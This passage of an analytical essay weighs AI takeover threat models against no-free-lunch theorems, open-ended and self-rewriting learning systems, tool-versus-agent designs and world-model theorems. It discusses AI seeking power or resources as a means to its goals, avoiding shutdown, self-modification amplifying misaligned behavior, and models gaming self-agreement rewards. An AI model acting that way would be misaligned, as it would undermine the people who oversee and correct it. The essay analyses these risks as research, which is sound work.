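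His measure also doesn't measure danger. A program that learned to find software flaws from an enormous number of examples would score poorly for efficiency, but the flaws it found would still be real. Efficient learning matters more in a threat model where the AI must handle situations that its training didn't cover and its developers didn't anticipate.

### Do the theorems prove too much?

If the theorems ruled out dangerous general learners, they would seem to rule out people, who are learners too. Yet people have driven other species to extinction and built nuclear weapons.

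LeCun and his co-authors can consistently answer that people are not general either, but the argument against the threat models still fails. If people are general, then some learners are general and the argument's second premise is false. If they aren't, then a system can be at least as powerful as humanity without being general, and the first premise is false unless someone shows that an AI would need more generality than people did.

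The reply shows that matter can be arranged into something with abilities as broad as a human's, but not that engineers can do this with computers, or that anything much broader is possible. It also blurs the difference between a person and a society. No individual could build a 747 alone, and Chollet notes that people become more general when they pool their efforts or use external tools. A critic could therefore say that the human example shows only that a large society of specialists can be general. But AI developers can run many copies of the same software, and the copies could divide the work as people do.

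Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, reconcile the theorems with human abilities in the usual way, by requiring intelligence to work only in worlds with regularities. But they point out that even in those worlds, a learner that makes stronger assumptions is more efficient on the problems that fit them, but fewer problems do. Anyone arguing that a machine would lose too much efficiency by being as general as a human would have to measure that trade-off, and the human brain is evidence that the loss is manageable.

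### A specialized system that can learn any human task

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as the field's goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). They define it as intelligence "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do". It must also be able to learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly an agent acquires new skills. They think learning from large amounts of unlabeled data and building internal models of how the world works are promising ways to reach SAI.

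They consider SAI feasible and universal generality infeasible for two reasons. An SAI doesn't have to be good at everything at once, since it can learn a task when needed. Beyond the human range, only useful tasks count, although they don't define "useful".

Humans can persuade voters, break into computer networks, run companies and design better AI. A system that met the definition could learn to outdo people at all of these. It would be adaptable by design and could potentially learn a wider range of tasks than humans can. An SAI might initially be unable to carry out some step in a threat model, but that would offer little protection if it could learn the step quickly.

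An SAI might be a collection of systems rather than a single mind, as a defender of specialisation could argue. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend building strong specialists and, where necessary, having engineers design ways to combine them. Such a design might be easier to control, but if the parts work together well enough to meet the definition of SAI, the collection is as broad as a single system that meets it.

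In the interview with Manyika, LeCun cites the no-free-lunch theorems as a reason why there can "never be a completely general intelligence", but he also says there is "no question in my mind" that machines will someday be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He doesn't fear such machines because he thinks that being intelligent doesn't make something want to dominate, a reason separate from the theorems.

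### How much breadth do current systems have?

In January 2026, Hassabis described current AI as "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). The next month, four researchers, including the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* that AI already had general intelligence by reasonable standards. They wrote that people infer one another's intelligence from what they say and do, and should judge machines the same way.

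The article drew objections from philosophers on Daily Nous. Tim Maudlin argued that behavior isn't enough to show intelligence, because an enormous table of stored answers could in principle pass any typed test without being intelligent. Will Conner thought it plausible that general intelligence requires, among other things, the ability to transfer knowledge between domains.

Transfer is different from wide training. A model trained on law, medicine and programming could be good at all three even if learning one didn't help it with the others. To test for transfer, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, leave programming out of one model's training, and compare them on law. Ordinary benchmark scores don't provide this comparison, but some are more informative about transfer than others.

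Chollet designed the ARC tests to measure learning rather than stored skill. In the first version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% in late 2024, in a run that Pfister and Jud estimated cost about $346,000. They were unconvinced by the result because a solver could try huge numbers of combinations of simple operations and check each one against the examples. They pointed out that most problems outside such puzzles don't let anyone test solutions freely in advance.

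ARC-AGI-3, a later version, is harder to solve this way. It consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to act to discover the rules and the goal.

A high score on such games is better evidence of adaptability than a high score on the grid puzzles, but it is weaker evidence of transfer between fields than of adaptability. Developers who know the format can also train models on similar games, which in Chollet's terms would be buying skill with training data.

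The Decoder reported that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini program, said in 2026 that AI models were strong at code and mathematics and that their reasoning kept getting more general. Both fields are unusually well suited to training because a computer can run a program or check a formal proof. Skill in them could therefore come from extensive practice and may not carry over to fields without such checks.

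Automatic checking can also help stop errors from building up over long tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues write that models which produce text one piece at a time make errors that "diverge exponentially" as the text gets longer. LeCun has expressed this with the formula (1 − e)ⁿ, the probability of getting n steps right if each has an error rate of e. Suppose a model writes a million-line proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. With an error rate of one in 100,000 per line, the formula gives a chance of about one in 22,000 that every line is right. The formula assumes that nobody corrects errors, but a model working in Lean can find out that a step is wrong and try again. Errors may still build up in tasks such as negotiation, where nothing checks each step so reliably.

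Language models that score well in one field also tend to score well in others. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found this pattern in 591 models across 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics, and psychologists find it in people too. In models, broad training could produce it without any transfer between fields, just as a student who takes extra classes in every subject will do better in all of them even if no class helps with another. The correlation doesn't rule out trade-offs either. A large model can beat a small one at everything and still be worse at chemistry than it would have been if its developers had used all their computing power for chemistry. This hardly matters for the threat models, because a system with enough resources can outperform people despite the trade-off.

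### Where the unevenness shows

*The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) provides the clearest support for specialised models. In this review of 186 papers on nine kinds of data, including tables, networks, time series, molecules and proteins, Rezaee asked whether a language model that receives such data as text can replace a model designed around the data's structure. Language models were competitive in some cases, such as predicting from very few examples, but Rezaee found no evidence that they could replace specialised models in general.

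Some of the reviewed experiments test transfer directly. Tan and colleagues removed the language model from three well-known systems for forecasting time series. The reduced systems were far smaller and forecast just as well or better, so training on language had contributed nothing useful to the original three. Fatemi and colleagues described the same networks of connected points to a language model in different wordings. Depending on the task, the wording changed the model's accuracy by between 4.8 and 61.8 percentage points.

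Researchers working on proteins, on tables and on chemistry have all gone back to adding specialized components to language models. Rezaee concludes that specialization is "relocated rather than eliminated", which agrees with what Goldfeder and colleagues say about routing.

The review also describes a case of successful transfer. TabPFN, a model for tables that contains no language model, learned from a huge variety of artificial tasks. With small adjustments to the input, it can also forecast time series and compete with well-tuned models designed for networks. So training on varied problems can produce a broadly useful inductive bias, though this one is for prediction from structured data, not for acting in the world.

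Rezaee selected the papers alone, and a check against a second rater showed only moderate agreement. The review also doesn't count it as replacement when a language model writes a program or calls a specialized tool. That is reasonable if the question is where the computation happens, but in a threat model, an agent that gets the right answer from AlphaFold still has that answer.

Robotics is a more basic weakness. LeCun observed in December 2025 that computers mastered calculus decades ago but robots still couldn't do what any cat can. One possible reason, which LeCun and Manyika discuss, is that a language model has to choose among a finite number of words, while nobody knows how to assign probabilities to every possible next frame of a video. If skill with words transferred easily to the physical world, the gap should have been much smaller. Robotics is therefore evidence that much of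 these models' breadth comes from wide training on the kinds of data developers have in abundance.

Language models also sometimes give a confident answer when they don't know. The four researchers in *Nature* wrote that this was becoming less common, and that people too have false memories and assert them confidently. A reader of Daily Nous replied that a philosophy professor could say roughly where an answer might be weak, while a language model's errors were unpredictable. In the interview with Manyika, LeCun expects future systems to predict how reliable their own predictions are, so he doesn't treat the problem as a permanent limit on learners. An agent that often guesses would be less reliable over a long plan, whether helpful or harmful.

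Vinyals also said in the same 2026 remarks that the models still could not learn from experience. A model may adapt well within one task and keep nothing from it afterward.

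## Can open-ended learning escape a fixed inductive bias?

A model that learns once from a fixed dataset keeps the inductive bias it got from its developers and data. In open-ended learning, a system learns through a process that keeps generating new problems. Supporters hope that such a system could widen its competence without limit, because each new skill would let it set itself harder and more varied problems. If it could also revise its own way of learning, it might replace a bias that served it badly.

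### What counts as open-ended?

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define the idea formally. A system produces a series of artifacts, such as designs, proofs or game strategies, and an observer tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting artifact T after studying the first t artifacts. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

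- **Novelty.** For any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). An observer who stops studying will always meet something harder to predict.
- **Learnability.** Whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T). Studying more of the series always improves the predictions.

An error of T − t would satisfy both conditions. After ten artifacts, the error would be 2 for the twelfth and 10 for the twentieth. After fifteen, the error for the twentieth would fall to 5. A television that shows random static isn't open-ended, because once an observer learns that the static is random, nothing in it is new to them. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels isn't open-ended either, because the past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

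The answer depends on the observer. A system that keeps inventing aircraft could be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse couldn't learn from the designs and an alien who knew far more wouldn't find them new.

Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human Go players, as open-ended within its one game. Its successive versions kept surprising experts, who could also learn from them. AdA, another system, trained on 25 billion task variants in a simulated 3D world. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, which the researchers attribute to the limited variety of the tasks and the size of the network. They don't count a language model trained on a fixed dataset as open-ended, because an observer who had fully modeled the data would eventually stop being surprised.

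Hughes and colleagues' main claim is that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended. They expect that such a system would have to gain new knowledge as people do, by proposing ideas, testing them and building on the results. They accept that a fixed dataset could in principle contain everything the system needs, but doubt that anyone could gather it efficiently in advance. This argument better supports the claim that open-ended learning is the fastest route to superhuman intelligence than the claim that it is essential. Their definition of open-endedness also doesn't measure competence. If a system's work became too advanced for people to learn from, the system would stop being open-ended for them without becoming any less capable.

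### A model that writes its own exercises

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained language models on programming exercises that the models wrote themselves. In simplified form, the process repeats these steps:

1. The model writes a short program and an input for it.
2. A computer runs the program twice, and discards the exercise if the program fails or gives two different outputs.
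3. The model attempts exercises in which one piece is missing, either the output, the input or the program itself.
4. The computer checks each answer by running code.
5. Training rewards the model for correct answers and for writing useful exercises.

If the model solves an exercise in a share s of its attempts, it gets a reward of 1 − s for writing that exercise. Exercises that it always or never solves get no reward. An exercise that it solves a quarter of the time therefore gets a reward of 0.75. As the model improves, it has to write harder exercises to get the same reward.

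The process started from a single trivial program that returns its input unchanged. The average score of a 7-billion-parameter model that already specialized in code rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics tests. The gain in mathematics is evidence of transfer, since all the exercises were about code. Models that other researchers had trained on human-selected coding problems gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle refers only to this stage of training; the model had already learned from a large body of human text and code.

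Later experiments show that such a process depends heavily on its checks. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, ran a similar process with and without the filter that rejects faulty programs. With the filter, the model's accuracy at predicting what programs print rose from 0.14 to between 0.67 and 0.71. Without it, accuracy fell below 0.01 under every reward they tried. One reward depended only on how well the model's 16 answers to a question agreed with one another, so the model could get full reward by giving the same wrong answer 16 times. With the filter, the model learned even under this reward. But the stable runs eventually stopped improving, which Pu and colleagues attribute to the model's limited ability to invent new problems.

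In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied why earlier methods stop improving. When the problem-writing model's reward depended only on how often the solver succeeded, the model drifted toward long, artificial problems. Late in one run, more than 80% of its theorems had conclusions that joined alternatives with "or". The researchers added another language model to score each problem for clarity and for relevance to a theorem the solver hadn't yet proved.

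With this guide, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for 200 rounds on about 3,300 theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It solved more of them than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each. The small model had practiced on those same theorems throughout, so the comparison shows that the process kept working for a long time but is weak evidence about which model is better at mathematics in general. Researchers also shaped the guide by reading the generated problems during a long trial run and instructing it to penalize the faults they found.

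*GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar et al., 2026) tied self-written coding exercises to difficult real questions. This raised the share of test problems solved within 20 attempts by 2.5% compared with exercises that were not tied to such questions.

### A program that rewrites its own code

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. For real software, such proofs are almost never available. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, use tests instead. Their system consists of coding agents, each of which is a language model plus software that lets it read, edit and run files. Each round has four steps:

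1. The system picks an agent from an archive, which at first contains only one. It favors agents that score well and have few descendants.
2. The agent analyzes records of its past test attempts and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

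After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks the researchers used from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20.0% for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves tools for editing part of a file instead of replacing it, and had learned to make several attempts and choose the best. Keeping weaker agents in the archive helped, because two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored below their own parents. The new code also raised the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model the run hadn't used, from 19.0% to 59.5%.

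The machine changed less of itself than its name suggests, since the language model, the tasks and the rule for picking parents all stayed the same. The process avoids Majumdar's objection to self-certification because it relies on test scores, but those scores steer it only toward what the tests measure.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also lets the agent rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements. A fixed supervisor could improve that procedure, but then something else would have to improve the supervisor, and so on. The system avoids this regress by putting everything in one program that can edit itself. On new test tasks, its score rose from 0.060 to 0.372 in designing rewards for training a simulated robot, and from 0 to 0.710 in predicting whether conferences had accepted papers. Some of the gain in predicting acceptance came from learning to give answers in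 the required format.

The improvement methods the system learned on these tasks then helped it build better graders for olympiad mathematics. This is stronger evidence of generality than a higher score on one test, because the system's skill at improving agents transferred. But the researchers write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement", which an intelligence explosion would require. The underlying language models, tasks and tests were still fixed.

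The 2026 survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 56.7% on 60 SWE-bench tasks, and that a system called Group-Evolving Agents scored 71.0% on the benchmark's human-checked version. Because the sets of tasks differ, these scores don't show which self-improvement method works best.

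### A bias about biases

A system that can rewrite its own way of learning still needs an inductive bias to choose a new one from experience. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorem that Ebtekar and colleagues proved for learning from past problems. A small example shows the counting argument behind the theorem.

Suppose each problem is a rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each of two inputs, so there are four possible rules. A learner has solved three of five problems. The last two could turn out in 4² = 16 ways, and each rule comes next in four of them. If all 16 are equally likely, each rule has a one-in-four chance of coming next, whatever the first three were. Adding a higher-level learner to choose among assumptions about how problems are related wouldn't help, because each rule would still have a one-in-four chance whichever assumption it chose.

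A machine that rewrites itself faces the same limit. Its starting code, its later observations and any random numbers it draws determine what it becomes, so we can treat the whole process as a single learner with a fixed inductive bias. In this sense, open-ended learning can't escape a fixed bias. The textbook theorem applies to that single learner, so it will do badly on some tasks.

Open-ended learning may not need to escape a fixed inductive bias, because a fixed bias can be very broad. Solomonoff induction, for example, gives some weight to every program. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that only a learner with unlimited resources could start out with such a bias and use it fully. A limited learner has to keep finding new candidate programs, so its bias builds up over time. The patterns it can find in practice may change enormously, even though its starting code limits what it could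 ever find. Similarly, someone who has learned calculus can see patterns they couldn't have seen as a child.

Current language models seem to be some way from the ideal. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) tested 26 models with up to 35 billion parameters on digit sequences produced by programs. It compared each model with a simple code that tracks only how often each digit has appeared. A predictor that gives this code a tenth of its weight can never trail it by more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. After 24 digits, the best model trailed by 4.5 bits and the median model by 36.5. The test didn't include the largest models, and predicting digits is a narrow task, but the result counts against the idea that training on text automatically produces a universal bias.

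### What can a system learn from its own output?

Zenil and colleagues also analyze what happens when a model trains only to imitate its own output. Let Q be the distribution of the current model's outputs and R that of its successor. The successor's expected error is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the unpredictability of the outputs, which the successor can't change. D(Q‖R) measures how far R is from Q and is zero only when they are the same. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy, so imitation alone gives no direction for improvement.

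Copying from a limited sample reduces diversity. If each generation draws N samples from the previous one and reproduces their frequencies exactly, then diversity, measured as the chance that two random outputs differ, is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N each generation. With 100 samples per generation, about 37% of the original diversity remains after 100 generations, and less than 1% after 500.

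Outside data can prevent this decline, even if its share keeps falling. In a simple model without sampling noise, if the share of outside data is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the original error remains after 99 rounds. If the share falls faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the original error never goes away.

Zenil and colleagues state in their paper's subtitle that self-improvement and the singularity, another name for an intelligence explosion, are not near "without symbolic model synthesis". Symbolic model synthesis means building and testing explicit programs, equations or rules, and a neural network that does this counts. They describe their thesis as "narrower than a universal impossibility theorem", and accept that game rules, proof checkers and experiments can give a system the correction it needs without any human data. Their argument is a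 good reason to expect little from a system that only imitates itself, but neither Absolute Zero nor the Darwin Gödel Machine works that way.

A second limit concerns facts about the outside world. The data-processing inequality is

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D)

Here M is an unknown fact, D is a system's data, and Y is anything the system computes from D. I measures how much information two things share. If someone chooses a password by rolling dice, and none of the system's data depend on the rolls, no amount of computation will reveal the password to the system.

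The inequality doesn't account for how hard it is to use the information in the data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess without human games. Anyone with enough computing power could produce the trained network from the rules of chess and the training program, which are both short. By the classical measures, the network therefore contains hardly any more information than they do. Yet it takes up megabytes and plays better than any person.

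Epiplexity is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Computation alone can increase it. To show this, researchers trained language models on cellular automata, which are rows of 0s and 1s that change step by step according to a fixed rule. Each new digit depends only on the old digit in that position and its two neighbors. The models had to predict how a row of 64 digits would look after 48 steps. They quickly learned everything there was to learn with rule 15 and made no progress with rule 30, but with rule 54 they kept improving as they used more computing power.

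The programs for the three rules are almost identical, so similar computations can produce trivial data, apparent noise or something worth studying. A system that generates its own data still has to find the useful data. Finzi and colleagues also warn that epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on any particular new task.

Zenil and colleagues agree that computation can reveal consequences already implicit in the data, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Ebtekar and colleagues similarly distinguish between what computation can discover and what requires observation. They suggest that with unlimited computing power, perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer, the design behind modern language models, but he could not have calculated what modern telescopes would observe.

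### A free lunch in self-play

In 2005 Wolpert and Macready proved that their search theorem has an exception. When players train against one another to produce a champion, some training methods are better than others even on average across all possible games.

For example, suppose a player has two possible moves, A and B, and the opponent has two possible replies. Each of the four combinations is a win or a loss for the player, so there are 16 possible games. The player may try two combinations and must then commit to a move. It succeeds only if that move wins against both replies.

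| Method | Games in which it succeeds |
|---|---|
| Try A against both replies. Keep A if it wins twice, and otherwise choose B. | 7 of 16 |
| Try A and B against the same reply. Choose a move that won. | 6 of 16 |

With the first method, the player succeeds in seven of the sixteen games. These are the four where A always wins and the three others where B always wins. With the second method, at least one move wins its test in twelve games, but the chosen move also beats the other reply in only six of them.

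The search theorem covers performance that depends only on the scores a method has seen. Here, success also depends on combinations the player hasn't tried, and the player learns more about a move's worst result by testing that move twice than by testing each move once. *Free Lunch or No Free Lunch* (2012) similarly explains that the value of a move depends on what both players do, so the theorem's basic assumptions don't hold.

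This exception matters more in theory than in practice. The advantage in the example is one game in 16, and most of the 16 games have no winning strategy. AlphaGo could become so strong because Go has regularities that a random table of wins and losses lacks.

### Where can self-generated practice widen competence?

Open-ended learning works best in fields where a computer can check results quickly and reliably, such as programming, formal mathematics and board games. If a check takes one second, a single machine can test 86,400 ideas a day. A system can then go far beyond the examples people gave it. But a program can pass every test and still have a security flaw, and a proof checker doesn't measure whether a theorem is worth proving.

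In other fields, a system needs observations of the world to find out, for example, how a drug affects patients or how voters respond to a message. A simulator can replace some of these observations, but practice inside it can't reveal where the simulator is wrong. Human judgments are also an imperfect substitute. In the paper-review task, the hyperagents learned to match conferences' decisions, and the researchers note that matching decisions doesn't test whether a system can write good reviews.

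Zenil and colleagues point out that an autonomous system could interact with the world without people, by reading instruments and running its own experiments. Its progress would depend on how quickly it could get results, which might take seconds in electronics and years in medicine. A critic of the threat models can therefore argue that an AI won't master biology or persuasion by practicing alone, but this argument is much weaker against an AI that can act, observe the results and learn from them.

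### Unpredictable by design

Hughes and colleagues warn that open-ended systems are "increasingly unpredictable by design". This follows from the novelty condition, since a safety reviewer who stops studying the system will eventually meet output that is harder to predict than any before it. Under the learnability condition, further study helps, but people may not be able to study the output as fast as the system produces it. Such systems also often lack a clear objective that designers could adjust. The danger increases when the systems act in the real world instead of a simulation.

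"Darwin Gödel Machine" adds that if the tests leave out safety, repeated self-modification could amplify misaligned behavior and make the code harder to understand. The researchers ran their agents in isolated environments with strict time limits, recorded every change, and found no harmful behavior. But Zhao and colleagues found that one of their models, based on Llama 3.1, occasionally produced disturbing reasoning, which they called an "uh-oh moment".

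Problems can also develop before ordinary tests reveal them. Pu and colleagues gradually let more faulty exercises through their filter while rewarding the model for agreeing with itself. When 5% of the faulty exercises got through, the gap between the model's reward and its true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Its accuracy on separate test problems of the same kind didn't collapse until 40% got through.

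## Does broad competence make a system goal-directed?

Open-ended learning may widen what a system can do, but the main threat models also assume that the system pursues goals, which is a separate property from competence. The grantmaker Holden Karnofsky, quoted in Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, explained the difference with Google Maps. The program works out the best route and shows it to the user, who can ignore it. Karnofsky calls such a program a tool, whereas an agent would work out the route in the same way and then drive it.

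The example shows that a system can be competent without pursuing a goal, and that a small change can turn such a tool into an agent. So the threat models depend on whether systems tend to acquire goals as they become more competent, and on whether people will give them goals even if they don't.

### Does intelligence bring a drive for power?

In their 2019 Scientific American article *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence supplies the means to reach a goal but not the goal itself. They point out that orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet the females don't seek dominance. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favored it, and among our primate ancestors intelligence also helped individuals gain rank. AI didn't evolve by natural selection, so they think it can serve whatever goals people set. In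 the interview with Manyika, LeCun accepts that AI systems may become better researchers than people but expects that "we will still be their boss".

One reply is that evolution could act on AI too. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has argued that natural selection among AI systems will give them drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, examines this claim. In *The Resource Frame*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler stresses that animals must stay alive to pass on their traits, whereas machine learning selects settings and designs for how well they perform a task. A model can do well by that standard even if its developers switch it off every night. Whether this selection produces goal-directed systems depends on what the tasks reward.

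Another reply is that an AI could seek power only as a means to some other goal, without any instinct for it. Takeover arguments rely on this step. *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a response to LeCun, observes that people have no instinct to poison ants and mostly don't enjoy it, but they do it effectively when ants invade the kitchen. Similarly, most people want money for what it buys. LeCun and Zador give a good reason to doubt that intelligence creates an urge to rule, but their argument doesn't cover a system that seeks control because control would help with its assigned task. It also assumes that developers can give a system the goal they intend.

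### Could many limited services do the work?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes a way to get very broad capability without an agent that has long-run goals. He pictures advanced AI as a collection of services, each of which performs a bounded task with bounded time and resources. One service might translate documents, another design machine parts, and another develop new services. The collection could grow to cover anything people ask for, even if no single service could do everything. Automated research could also improve AI quickly without an agent that rewrites itself, because the improvement would come from the whole research process.

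Bostrom has argued that any level of intelligence can serve almost any goal, and Drexler points out that this includes small goals. Acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown are useful mainly to a system whose goals extend indefinitely into the future. A translation service may need to know a lot about the world to translate a history book well, but seizing more computers would only delay the translation.

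Drexler also doubts that competition will force people to give up control. In markets and on battlefields, the need for speed can justify letting machines make tactical decisions. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and leave more time, so people can consult an AI, evaluate the advice and decide for themselves.

If developers kept to this design, they would not build the self-directed agents central to the threat models, although a group of services might still act together in harmful ways. But Drexler argues only that such agents are unnecessary. He accepts that people will want systems that plan and act in the world, and he warns that AI services could make dangerous agents easier to develop. Organizations that use the services could also pursue power.

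Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his model fitted the age of language models "quite well", though he hadn't foreseen the technology. A chatbot that answers millions of separate requests looks like a provider of bounded services. But developers can also turn the same language model into an agent by running it in a loop, giving it tools and a goal, and letting it choose its next step.

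### Why would anyone build agents?

Gwern's essay gives an economic reason to remove people from a process. If a person takes up a share h of the time the process needs, even an infinitely fast AI can speed it up by a factor of at most 1/h. For example, if a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading decision takes, the limit is a factor of two. The faster the AI becomes, the more its owner gains by removing the person.

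Human involvement may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where human players use computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong move, increasingly decided games. Users also want results more than advice. Someone who asks for directions, for example, usually wants to be at the destination. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, a supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, says that AI companies are building agents because their users want them.

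Drexler's distinction between tactics and strategy is a partial answer, but when a company automates thousands of small decisions, those decisions may together determine its strategy. Still, removing human approval doesn't give a system long-run goals. For example, a trading program can place orders all day without approval and without planning for the following week.

Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think. It can also choose to do nothing, so with enough data to learn when acting helps, the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool. But Gwern uses "action" broadly enough to include a network's choice of which part of a photograph to examine closely, which it can make with no aim beyond labeling the photograph. The argument is therefore better evidence that useful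 systems will make many choices for themselves than that they will have ambitions.

Training on long tasks links competence to goal-directedness more closely. In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Soares observes that the AI systems of the time were poor at long projects, such as novel large-scale engineering, and showed little behavior that looked like wanting. He thinks the two go together. Someone who builds a bridge will face late deliveries, bad weather and wrong measurements, and no list of instructions can cover every problem. A system that finishes the bridge anyway has to keep choosing actions that bring the bridge closer to completion, which is what it means to be goal-directed. Training that rewards only finished projects will favor systems that do this.

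Soares calls the point "almost tautological", which makes it hard to deny but also limits what follows from it, because finishing the bridge requires only the goal of finishing the bridge. One commenter on the post objected that a person can plan the destruction of the world without wanting to carry it out. The reply was that this person still wants something, such as to produce a plan. Both points seem right. A system that wants only to deliver a good plan and then stop would fit Drexler's model, while one that wants the planned outcome would fit the threat models. Success on long tasks doesn't by itself show how far a system's goals extend beyond the task.

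### What must a competent agent know?

A mathematical result gives a more exact link between an agent's competence and its internal world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "world model" ambiguous. Here it means a model that predicts what will happen after each possible action. LeCun considers such models essential for planning, because a system with one can search for a series of actions that leads to a chosen outcome.

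Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a world model, whatever its design or training. They make these assumptions:

- The world has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities that govern the world never change.
- The agent has at least two possible actions, sees the current state completely and doesn't choose at random.
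- Someone gives the agent a goal, which is a sequence of steps or a choice between several sequences. The number of steps in the longest sequence is the goal's depth.
- For every goal with a depth of up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. A perfect agent has δ = 0.

Let p be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. An observer who gives the agent suitable goals and watches its choices can calculate an estimate p̂ that satisfies

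|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose a robot's world contains a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes and then swings shut. An observer who doesn't know this figure offers the robot a choice. It can press a red button and then aim for at most k openings in ten pushes, or press a blue button and aim for more than k. The goal has depth 21, with one step for the button and two for each push.

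The chance of at most two openings is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%. A perfect robot therefore presses blue when k is 0, 1 or 2, and red when k is 3 or more. Without touching the door, the observer sees the switch at three out of ten and estimates the probability as 0.3.

A less competent robot reveals less. If δ is 0.5, it may press either button when k is 2 or 3, because the less likely result is still more than half as likely as the other. The switch can then come at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4. The general formula gives these limits on the error when p is 0.3:

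| Goal depth (n) | Perfect agent (δ = 0) | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.145 | 0.205 | 0.458 |
| 201 | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.145 |
| 2,001 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

Longer goals and greater competence both require a more accurate model. Even an agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate needs an accurate model if it keeps that rate on very long goals. Rare events are an exception. If an event's true probability is 0.001, the limit on a perfect agent's error at depth 201 is about 0.003, three times that probability, so the agent could be highly competent and still misjudge a rare disaster. An agent that aims only at the next moment needs no such model, because it can choose the better action without knowing how likely either is to work.

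Richens and colleagues tested the idea in random artificial worlds with 20 states and five actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions. The models recovered from them were still accurate on average, and improved as the agents mastered longer goals.

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose at random and can't see everything. This version requires δ to be below 1/2, because an agent that flips a coin between the red and blue buttons can always get at least half of the best possible success rate, and its choices reveal nothing about the door. Cifuentes also warns that the extension to hidden states might fail if speed mattered. The proof lets the agent wander at random with no time limit, which few real tasks allow.

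The theorem is about agents that pursue goals someone gives them. It does not show that an agent has goals of its own, or that a system with a world model will start to pursue goals. Richens and colleagues add that the theorem shows the agent's behavior encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

The result still matters for the threat models, because a world model can help with any well-defined goal. An agent that is competent at enough harmless goals already has much of the knowledge it would need for a harmful one. Critics can also use the theorem, because it implies that learning to reach long-term goals is at least as hard as learning to predict the world accurately. An agent may therefore be unreliable wherever people or markets are too unpredictable to model. Unlike the no-free-lunch theorems, this limit depends on the agent's actual surroundings, but it applies to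 human planners as well.

### Do current agents keep to their goals?

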